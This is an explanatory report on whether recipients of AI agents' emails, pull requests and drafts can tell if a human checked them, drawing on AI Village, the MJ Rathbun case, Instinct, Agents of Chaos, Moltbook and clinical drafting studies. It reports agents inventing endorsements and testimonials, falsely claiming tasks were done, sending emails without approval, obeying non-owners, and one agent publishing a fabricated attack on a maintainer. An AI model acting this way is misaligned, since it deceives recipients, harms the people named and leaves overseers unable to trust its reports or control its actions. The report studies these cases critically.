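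A human name on an email can also be evidence against supervision, because careful operators may tend to label their agents as AI while careless ones leave a human name in place. If the name appeared on 50% of checked emails and 90% of unchecked ones, an email with the name would have only about a 45% chance of having been checked, compared with 60% for agent emails in general. Nobody has measured these shares for real email, but the two should be close to equal where a mail program adds the same signature to everything sent from an account.

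### From agents to messages

Bayes' rule also needs a starting figure, and a recipient could easily choose the wrong one, such as the reported share of agents that are supervised. Most agents can be supervised even when most of their messages are not, as the following hypothetical numbers show.

Most emails from agents can go unchecked even when most of the agents are supervised. Suppose 100 agents write to suppliers. Ninety have a person who checks every email, and each sends 2 emails a day, for a total of 180. The other ten have no supervision and each send 100 emails a day, for a total of 1,000. No human has checked about 85% of the 1,180 emails that suppliers receive each day.

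The result depends on how many more emails the unsupervised agents send. In the table, the 90 supervised agents stay at 2 emails a day, and only the output of the other ten changes.

| Emails a day from each unsupervised agent | Total emails a day | Share with no human check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10% |
| 18 | 360 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,180 | 85% |

There is good reason to expect a difference in this direction, because checking takes time. Someone who spends two minutes on each draft would need more than three hours to check 100, so an operator who wants to send that many every day has a strong incentive to stop checking. On the other hand, many unattended agents may never write to outsiders. The most autonomous kinds of work that Anthropic identified included checking the health of computer systems and watching an inbox for urgent messages, though they also included sending meeting reminders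 to participants.

Anthropic's 73% is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't measure how many agents or messages have a human involved. A programming agent might edit 300 files with its user present while a sales agent emails 50 strangers with nobody present. If each edit and each email is one tool call, 86% of the calls involve a human, but none of the emails do. Anthropic cautions that its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, as programming agents do.

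Both calculations apply to the potter with the order for 400 mugs. If the café chain's email were a random one from the 1,180, and all of them carried a human name, the chance that a person had checked it would be about 15%. To raise that to 90%, she would need a cue that was 50 times as common on supervised emails as on unsupervised ones. The real chance that an email was checked depends on who writes to her. A potter with a public address probably gets a lot of bulk email. But a regular customer's agent might write twice a month, with its owner reading every word.

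## What happens when agents email strangers?

Companies rarely publish what their agents send, so the fullest record of agents writing to strangers comes from AI Village, an experiment run by the non-profit Sage. It gives each of a group of AI agents a computer and a Google account and sets them goals, usually a new one each week. The experiment began in April 2025, and anyone can follow the agents' work on its website. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers want to see what agents do on their own. They typically send one message to set the goal and one to four more during the week. When the agents began emailing strangers, nobody checked the emails before they went out.

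### Emails to charities and game journalists

In late October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. They built a website to help people find out which benefits they could claim. Reddit blocked them when they tried to promote it there, so they turned to email. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), an AI-written summary that may contain errors, reports that they had contacted more than 50 organisations by the end of the first day. For another goal, a daily puzzle game, they wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts.

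*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post by AI Village's organisers, reports that four agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

One charity, Heifer International, replied, with two employees sending rejections to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal as proof that Heifer's staff had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents then exaggerated the claim further in later emails. In one, they told another charity that Heifer had tested the site's loading speed, although an agent had run that test. In another, they wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", although its own memory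 file still recorded the rejection.

The emails about the game also contained false claims. Agents said that teachers and healthcare organisations were already using it, and they invented testimonials and player numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the host of one channel that it had been following the channel "for years".

Some of these invented claims work much like false cues. A charity worker who reads that Heifer has tested a tool may conclude that people have already checked it, and a claim to have been a loyal viewer for years suggests a human sender. The organisers had not told the agents to make either claim. While working on a different goal, the agents recruited volunteers for an experiment they had designed. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers had to step in to keep the agents from misleading participants about whether an ethics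 board had approved the experiment.

Most of the agents started their game emails accurately but became less accurate after about five to ten of them. An operator who read only the first five drafts might have seen nothing wrong. This change over time also makes the agents hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails, but seven may be too few for the problem to show. Tekofsky warns against generalising from the Village, and adds that models from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier models that year. Developers have released several generations of models since.

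### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked the agents to do random acts of kindness, and said an act would count only if the person confirmed they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), which is also an AI-written summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The agents developed a strict procedure for proving that each email had been sent. By Christmas Day they had logged 157 acts and received one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

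That day Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the most common way of encoding text on the internet. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the Village's logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It typed the address, the subject and six paragraphs of praise in separate sessions because its sessions kept ending before it had finished. Then it clicked "Send" and checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. The log entry about the sent email came about six minutes after the one about the address. The agent had already written to Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, that morning.

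The email's sender name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", its signature named the model and AI Village, and a notice at the bottom stated that Pike was interacting with an AI system. This disclosure was nearly complete, so a legal duty to disclose, such as the EU's rules on agents' emails, would have changed little.

Pike was furious anyway. On Bluesky, he attacked the people responsible for "taking the time to have your vile machines thank me". His wording suggests he thought someone had decided to thank him, though one angry post is weak evidence of what he believed. No person had made that decision. The organisers had asked for kindness in general, and the agent chose Pike, looked up his address and wrote the text. A reader who knows that an AI wrote an email can still easily assume that a person wanted it sent.

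Willison's main criticism is that agents, which will obviously make mistakes, are allowed to email strangers "without any human review". Contacting a stranger takes up some of that person's time, and Willison thinks a human should still decide whether to do it. The Pike email supports him. Willison points to no factual error in it, so a reviewer who checked only for accuracy would probably have let it through. Someone also needed to ask whether Pike would want the email at all.

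### What the organisers changed

Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied to Willison on Twitter that the agents need real accounts for the project to learn how well they handle real tasks, and that they had not emailed many people until recently. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* also quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. But he conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the agents' instructions when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty.

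That concession is the most important part of the reply, because the organisers had published their post about the fabricated claims on 21 November, nearly five weeks before the email to Pike. They had found the problem by reading the agents' emails after they were sent. Such a review protects later recipients only if the reviewers act on what they find, and the agents could still email anyone.

Van Rossum answered his thank-you email with the single word "Stop." After the complaints, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and soon also banned them from posting code or comments on GitHub. Willison at first thought taking away the email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could register a new one.

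The organisers later went further and required agents to get approval before contacting a real person. An agent must now submit the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Nobody had asked whether the Pike email would do that. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated this value or ignored it. But agents may still reply without approval to people who wrote to them first, and when the organisers refuse a request, only an instruction keeps the agent from sending the message anyway.

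### Emails from a person's own account

Unlike Pike, people who receive email from a personal assistant such as Instinct often can't see that an AI wrote it, because Instinct can send email from its user's account. In August 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her first. The email was harmless, but she no longer trusted the assistant and disconnected it from her email, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

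Those changes did not prevent a similar case soon afterwards. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, a first-hand review from October, Bhatia (2026) describes drafting a reply to a company's PR representative with help from Instinct, which sent the email while Bhatia was still working out what to say. Nothing bad came of it, but the representative had no way of knowing that the text was unfinished. Bhatia had helped write the draft and was looking at it, but had not approved it. Bhatia has since told Instinct always to ask for permission. Like the Village's first fix, this works only as long as the agent follows the instruction.

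Official and public records contain little about the people who receive such emails. Two entries on the Instinct affair do not mention them. The AI Incident Database lists Stanton, Instinct's users and other account holders as harmed. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, names consumers as the affected group and classes the affair as a hazard because no one had documented actual harm.

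In a case from October 2026, a recipient made this mistaken assumption. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells an account by Shane Mac, who runs a software company. Mac had set up an agent to send him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts in a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted the first report in a channel called "Exec-team" on Slack, his company's messaging service. The name on the account was enough to suggest that Mac had posted it himself. His head of product noticed that something was wrong, but thought Mac had made a mistake while trying to post the company's bank balance, and wrote to him.

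### Six emails in a minute

An agent's sending speed can also suggest that nobody is reviewing its emails. A post on AI Weirdness, a blog about AI, describes six unsolicited emails that its writer received within a minute, all from an AI agent. Nobody could have read each one before it went out, unless someone had approved them as a batch beforehand. Sending speed is one of the few clues that recipients can check themselves, although an operator could remove it by adding a delay between emails. The post argues that anyone who lets an agent deal with people unsupervised risks annoying or even harassing them, and that companies perhaps shouldn't offer such tools at all.

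Other agents have approached people because of their work. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes an email that an agent sent to the AI researcher Cameron Berg under the name "Isabella Cognita". Agents have also written to the security expert Bruce Schneier.

### What an agent's own account is worth

A recipient who doubts an email may reply to ask who is behind it, or to ask the agent to correct something. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be careful with the agent's answer. In the study, 20 AI researchers interacted over two weeks with six agents that had email accounts, a shared chat service and broad control over their own virtual machines. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents fail.

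The agents repeatedly misrepresented what people intended, who had authority and who owned what. They also carried out requests from people other than their owners. An outsider who receives an agent's message can therefore be wrong to assume even that its owner asked for it, since the request may have come from another outsider.

In several cases the agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so at the request of someone who was not its owner, it reset its email program instead and announced success. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail, and the agent had not properly verified that the confidential information was gone. A customer who asks an agent to delete her data or cancel a wrong order could likewise be told that the task is done when it is not.

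Some failures happened without an attacker. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and a human should take over. But the agents rarely used their ability to act on their own, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

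The study shows that these failures can happen, and was not designed to measure how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and they ignored the security advice for the software they used, which is not meant for agents that deal with several people. But an agent with a public email address also deals with strangers, some of whom may want it to fail.

### How much harm have these emails done?

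The best-documented harm is wasted time, and so far it is small. If 300 people each spent a minute on an unwanted thank-you email, they lost five hours in total, so Binksmith's description of the burden as minimal is fair for his project. The burden could grow quickly, though, because sending email takes so little effort. An agent that kept up six emails a minute for a whole day would send 8,640, far more than in any of the cases above, and people would need 72 hours in total to read them at half a minute each.

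There is less evidence that recipients believe false claims in unsolicited emails. No charity or journalist is known to have acted on the claims that the Village agents made up, perhaps because so few of the emails arrived. But agents' false claims have misled people in other settings, as when Cursor's customers believed a login policy that its AI support agent had invented.

The people and organisations named in these messages have suffered some damage. Heifer's name appeared on endorsements it never gave, although nobody has shown that this harmed it. Willison saw several comments from people outraged at Anthropic over the Pike email because the signature named its model, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment. Mac's colleagues saw his savings and his largest expenses. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an organisation that promotes AI governance,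 warns that the next unauthorised email could cost someone "a job, a marriage or a lawsuit". None of the cases here had consequences that serious. The one clear financial loss Vogel mentions is a $200 cancellation fee, which an investor had to pay after Instinct reserved a restaurant table when he had only asked what was available.

These cases may understate the harm, because the worst mistakes could be ones that nobody traces to an agent. The details of the Village emails are known only because the organisers publish their logs. Someone who gets a false claim from an ordinary business account has no logs to check and may never learn that an agent was involved. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. Half took at least 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. The record covers more than email, but it suggests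 that even operators are slow to notice what their agents have done.

The concern that agents' emails will reduce trust in genuine ones is still mostly speculative, because none of these cases measured that effect. The closest evidence is Zhu and Molnar's experiment, in which readers thought less of a sender when they knew a chatbot might have written the email. If unwanted emails from agents make more readers consider that possibility, they will also hurt people who write their own emails. For example, a programmer who writes to thank Pike for his work may now have to convince him that the email came from a person.

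## What happens when code reviewers deal with an agent left to itself?

Anyone can read, copy and propose changes to the code of open-source software. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people submit proposed changes as pull requests. A project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, read these requests and decide which to accept.

Reviewers can test code, unlike an email, no matter who wrote it. But tests don't show why the author chose one approach over another, or what might break next year. Reviewers learn that by asking the contributor, so whoever answers has to understand the code. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, requires contributors to be able to explain whatever they submit, whether or not an AI wrote it. They must also own the copyright or include a compatible licence, which tests can't confirm.

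Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts from February 2026, Shambaugh explains that the project required a human in the loop for any new code. Its version of this rule was fairly demanding, because the person had to show that they understood the change.

The rule also protects the easy tasks that projects label "good first issue" so that newcomers can learn on them. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recalls spending longer describing and measuring one such task than he would have needed to do it himself. That effort is worthwhile if a newcomer learns from the task and stays with the project, which an agent is unlikely to do.

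### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted code for that task. The account's website presented "MJ Rathbun" as an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the pull request, a step he considered routine.

The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented made-up details as fact. In a second post, it called the dispute "Two Hours of War". The agent later apologised on GitHub and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

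Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent and did not assume that a human was supervising it. He replied on GitHub that it was unclear how much human oversight there had been. Other people had less information, and about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotes that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it. Meanwhile, the maintainers decided that the proposed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever had written it.

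Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

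The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments. They described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not reviewed the attack before it appeared. When the agent told them about the negative reactions, they answered only that it should "act more professional". They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

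If this account is true, the agent could reach its operator and kept reporting to them, even after the attack, but the operator usually told it to answer without asking. The operator had told the agent to keep a blog so that they could review its work afterwards. The blog also gave the agent a place to publish whatever it wrote about other people, and the attack appeared there.

### Three explanations and the evidence for them

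Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave rough odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours. It researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could. The operator denied directing it. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. |
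| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | Nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story. They could send the agent messages throughout, they waited six days to come forward, and they may have wanted attention. |
| A human posed as an AI, with no agent involved | 5% | No attack of this kind had happened before, and a study seemed to show that humans often posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. |

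The activity record is the best evidence. Shambaugh used GitHub data to show that the account was active at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. This makes it very unlikely that a human was posing as the agent. But it hardly helps to decide whether the operator asked for the attack or the agent acted on its own, because the record would look much the same if the operator had sent the agent a single message in the eighth hour. The agent's posts read like typical AI text, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and wanders more. That suggests an AI wrote the attack, but doesn't show whether anyone asked for it.

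Only the operator can say directly whether anyone asked for it, and they have a reason to play down their part. They shared the file that defines the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent had published a copy that matches except for a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could also post to the agent's blog, so that copy doesn't independently confirm the operator's version.

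Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who wrote it. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own personality file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines, the agent changed or added others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

Shambaugh also treats the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present. But the operator says they knew about the negative reactions and left the agent running. A post can stay up even when someone is watching, if that person doesn't mind it.

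Willison's short post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), was similarly cautious. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but that a person could also easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. Shambaugh's 75% estimate is one person's judgement, and he was the target, but it seems reasonable, mostly because a person who wanted a fight would probably not have had the agent apologise so soon.

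If the operator did approve the attack, then a human checked this action before it took effect. That is the strongest form of supervision, but it would not have helped Shambaugh. Sterz and colleagues' standard for effective oversight includes the overseer's intention to do the job, which is even harder for an outsider to check than whether anyone was watching.

Few reviewers will have as much evidence as Shambaugh, who had a detailed activity record, the agent's personality file, a statement from the operator and the help of interested strangers. He still saw a one in four chance that a human had chosen to attack him. The private messages between operator and agent might settle the matter, but GitHub doesn't hold them. The agent's own account didn't help, because it said both that its operator had told it after the incident not to waste effort arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed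 itself.

### When people assume that nobody is steering

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit an agent with something that a human told it to do. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Agents appeared to claim consciousness and start a religion, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. But 404 Media found "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on the site.

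Shambaugh cites an estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots, but the study behind that number, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), found something different. Li measured how evenly each agent spaced its posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals and that human prompts would disturb the pattern.

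The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li classed agents above 1 as human-influenced and those below 0.5 as autonomous. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8% were above 1, 15.3% were below 0.5, and the rest were unclear.

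The 54.8% is a share of agents. The human-influenced share of posts could well be lower, because the agents classed as autonomous typically posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones. "Human-influenced" also includes real agents whose owners told them to post something, which is different from humans pretending to be agents. The study left out 82% of the agents because they had posted too little, and the 5,387 agents above the threshold were less than 10% of all those in the data.

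Li had no agents whose human involvement was already known, so the method is hard to check. The main test was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to restore their agents' access by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that human-operated agents came back first. But an owner who logs in quickly isn't necessarily writing the agent's posts. Elsewhere Li says the opposite, that scheduled agents needed no manual work and resumed before the humans returned.

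The result also changed a lot in five days. In Li's version of 7 February, only 36.8% of agents counted as human-influenced, and the content of their posts and their owners' profiles were consistent with the timing. In the version of 12 February, which had more data, neither was significantly associated with the timing. Li attributes the later version's higher figure to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the calculation.

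Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, wanted to know whether agents resemble their owners. Humans posting as agents would have distorted the answer, so the researchers tried two timing rules to identify human-controlled accounts in data from Moltbook's first week.

| Study | Agents examined | Share flagged for human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Li, 7 February version | 7,807 with at least three posts | 36.8% |
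| Li, 12 February version | 9,838 with at least five posts | 54.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, several timing features combined | 10,659 with an identifiable owner | 8.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, variation in the gaps between posts | the same 10,659 | 20.1% |

The studies cover different agents and periods, but their figures vary too widely for any of them to be a reliable estimate. It seems safe to say only that people steered a substantial number of the agents.

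None of the figures measures supervision, either. Someone who tells an agent to post about consciousness may never read the result, while the owner of a perfectly regular agent may read every post. Owners also influence their agents without sending any messages. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that humans write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, so a harmful post doesn't necessarily reflect the agent's own intent. Shapira and colleagues found that a person still played some part in most of the seemingly autonomous actions in their experiment, such as restarting a job or telling the agent to check its email.

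When assigning blame, readers who treat MJ Rathbun as a rogue machine may overlook the person who told it not to ask before answering.

### What it costs reviewers

Attacks like the one on Shambaugh are rare, but reviewers often receive poor AI submissions. The best-known example comes from curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet. Since April 2019, the project had run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

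Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some of the bad reports took a long time to disprove, because a claim about a security flaw can look convincing until someone traces it through the code. Stenberg wrote that handling the reports took "a serious mental toll".

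It isn't clear how many of these reports came from unsupervised agents. People who wanted the reward probably sent many of them without checking what the AI wrote. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blames the bounty for encouraging people to "find and make up" problems in bad faith. The volunteer who opens the report is in much the same position either way, because no person has checked the claim before it arrives.

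AI has also helped curl. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a news article in which Stenberg says that over 100 useful reports prepared with AI led to fixes. A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have blocked those too. After a month's break, curl began accepting security reports again through HackerOne, a company that manages them for software projects, but without paying for them. Axios adds that AI models are getting better at finding flaws. The share of useless reports may therefore fall, but volunteers will still have to check the good ones.

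### Can projects enforce their rules?

Matplotlib has tightened its rules on AI over time. An earlier version of its *Contributing guide* required only that people who used AI understand their changes and be able to explain them. The newer version bars agents from opening pull requests, reporting issues or posting comments. It also bars contributors from using AI for problems they couldn't solve alone, and says that Matplotlib will close AI-generated pull requests for "good first issues".

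Other projects have different rules. NumPy allows AI-generated code if the contributor discloses it and a human checks it before submitting. silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's rules but also keeps AI away from easy tasks. The Carpentries, which teaches coding skills to researchers, bans contributions from agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because agents "completely remove the human-in-the-loop" once someone has set them up. Cookiecutter Django's *Generative AI* encourages people to use any tools they like, provided their contributions show "meaningful human intervention".

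Most of these rules depend on supervision, but a reviewer can't see whether a human checked the code. Matplotlib asks contributors, in its form for new pull requests, whether they used AI and how. An honest answer usefully discloses AI use, but it is little evidence of whether anyone read the code carefully. Reviewers could ask the contributor to explain a change, but an agent can write a good explanation too. NumPy forbids contributors to let AI speak for them, but a reviewer sees only text, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

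Maintainers have to rely on their own judgement. When a contribution to The Carpentries seems to break the policy, maintainers can send a standard reply asking for changes, clarification or human review. A careless contributor then has a chance to do the checking, but a dishonest one can falsely claim to have done it. Maintainers will also sometimes suspect a person who wrote every line, because a newcomer who has a stiff style or used AI to translate a comment could easily look like an agent.

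The rules work best against agents that identify themselves. Shambaugh could close MJ Rathbun's pull request at once because its website identified it as an AI agent. An operator who wanted the code accepted would have done better to hide that, so strict enforcement against declared agents may encourage other operators to pass their agents off as people. And no matplotlib rule could have kept the attack off the agent's own blog.

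Matplotlib may ban people who break its rules or report them to GitHub, and Tsai quotes a warning from curl that it will ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time. Such threats may deter someone who contributes under their own name, but they matter much less to an anonymous operator, who can set up another agent under a new name. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make operators liable for their agents, and ways to trace agents to their operators.

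curl's decision to stop paying avoids the problem, because it works without anyone having to decide whether a report came from an agent, a careless person or a careful one. The drawback is that careful researchers lose the reward too. A project could also talk to contributors directly. Matplotlib already holds a monthly online meeting for newcomers, and a short conversation there would be better evidence that a person understands a change than any box on a form. But volunteers don't have time to do that for every small fix, and a contributor who can explain one pull request may still let an agent send the next ten.

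## Does a person's name on a message mean that the person read it?

AI now drafts many of the messages that professionals send under their own names, and the professional may do no more than approve them. An anonymous account gives a code reviewer little reason to think that anyone checked its submission, but a professional's name looks like much better evidence because the professional could lose their licence. Doctors' replies to patients are the best case to study, because hospital software records much of what happens to each draft and researchers have tested how well doctors catch the errors.

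### From the patient's question to the reply

Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can see test results and write to their care team. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic increased the number of messages by 157% and that the number has stayed high since. Many clinicians now answer messages outside working hours. Hospitals hope that AI-drafted replies will help. The best-studied drafting tool is part of Epic, a widely used electronic health record system.

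Suppose a mother writes to her son's doctor that the boy has been vomiting since the morning and is very thirsty. The software passes her message to a language model, sometimes with parts of the boy's record, and shows the doctor the model's draft below her message. The doctor can choose "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". A doctor who starts with the draft can edit it or leave it unchanged before sending it. Either way, the mother gets a reply from her son's doctor.

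The tool can't send anything itself, so a doctor has to approve each action, which is the strongest form of supervision. To do this properly, the doctor has to read the mother's message closely enough to form an opinion before reading the draft, compare the draft with the boy's record, which the model may not have been given, and consider what the draft leaves out. A doctor can skip all of this and still press "send", and the mother would get the same text.

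### What doctors missed in a simulation

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested how well 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four of the drafts contained serious errors. One got the name of a medication wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

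At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft without edits. Only one doctor caught all four errors. For each error, at least four doctors must have edited the draft without correcting it. So even an edited draft is weak evidence that a doctor checked the medical content, since someone can reword a greeting without thinking about the diagnosis.

The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less watchful, because people tend to grow complacent as a system becomes more reliable. They also suggest that a plausible answer may have kept doctors from considering other diagnoses, and that overworked doctors may welcome any relief despite the risks. These explanations are not separate findings, but complacency fits what the doctors said afterwards, when 90% reported trusting the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe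 to use.

The simulation had only 20 doctors and no real patients, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in practice. Doctors may be more careful with patients they know, or less careful at the end of a long day. Still, the doctors in the simulation did better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

Reviewers have done much better with another kind of medical text. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient can probably remember what was said, whereas a doctor answering a portal message may have only the message to go on. The review adds that omissions are particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The missed ketoacidosis was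 an omission, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged it.

### Drafts in real clinics

In real clinics, doctors don't use most drafts. In the three pilots for which Hu and colleagues give overall rates, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of them. In one of these pilots, usage later rose to 35.8%, and clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, clinicians made little or no change to between one in 14 and one in seven of the drafts they used. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

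This is more reassuring than the simulation, in which over a third of the doctors sent each faulty draft untouched. Doctors in clinics can discard a draft they dislike and write their own reply, so the drafts they use are probably better than average. But they may also discard a draft without reading it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of their drafts. The software had written drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. The researchers couldn't be certain whether people read the drafts they didn't use. According to TechTarget, they estimated that reading a draft as well as the patient's message would increase the time per message by 135%.

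That estimate matters because hospitals adopted the drafts largely to save time. Four studies measured whether the drafts did so. Physician's Weekly summarises the first, a pilot led by Patricia Garcia, and UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication* describes the second, a randomised trial. The third is the New York study. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports the fourth, which was much larger than the New York study and took place at Columbia University's medical centre.

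| Study | Clinicians | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia's pilot (Physician's Weekly) | 162 | No change in the time spent reading, writing or replying |
| UC San Diego | 52 with drafts, 70 without | More time reading, no change in time replying, longer replies |
| New York (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses*) | 75 | Patients got replies 6.76% sooner |
| Columbia (Yesil) | 1,542 | Replies took 8.6% longer after the tool's introduction, but 29.5% less time when the clinician used a draft |

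The Columbia researchers analysed 983,154 first replies sent between March 2023 and May 2025. Their two figures seem to contradict each other, possibly because clinicians use drafts for the easiest questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Both figures also measure how long patients waited, not how long clinicians spent on each reply, so a doctor could answer sooner and still read with care.

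The tool also affected when clinicians worked. When a message arrived outside working hours, clinicians who used a draft were 4.52 percentage points more likely to reply outside working hours too. Yesil attributes this to ready-made drafts making it easy to answer from home. No one has measured whether doctors read less carefully at home in the evening, but it wouldn't be surprising if they did.

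AI-drafted messages take longest to edit when editing matters most. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that Poursoltan and colleagues found physicians spent the most time per message on those about clinical interpretation, although scheduling edits took more time in total because they were so common. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Burdick says physicians report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But rewriting three quarters of a draft may take longer than starting afresh. The Dartmouth article accompanies an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that this analysis found drafts often missed clinical context. A doctor in a hurry can therefore save the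 most time by checking less carefully the drafts that need the most correction.

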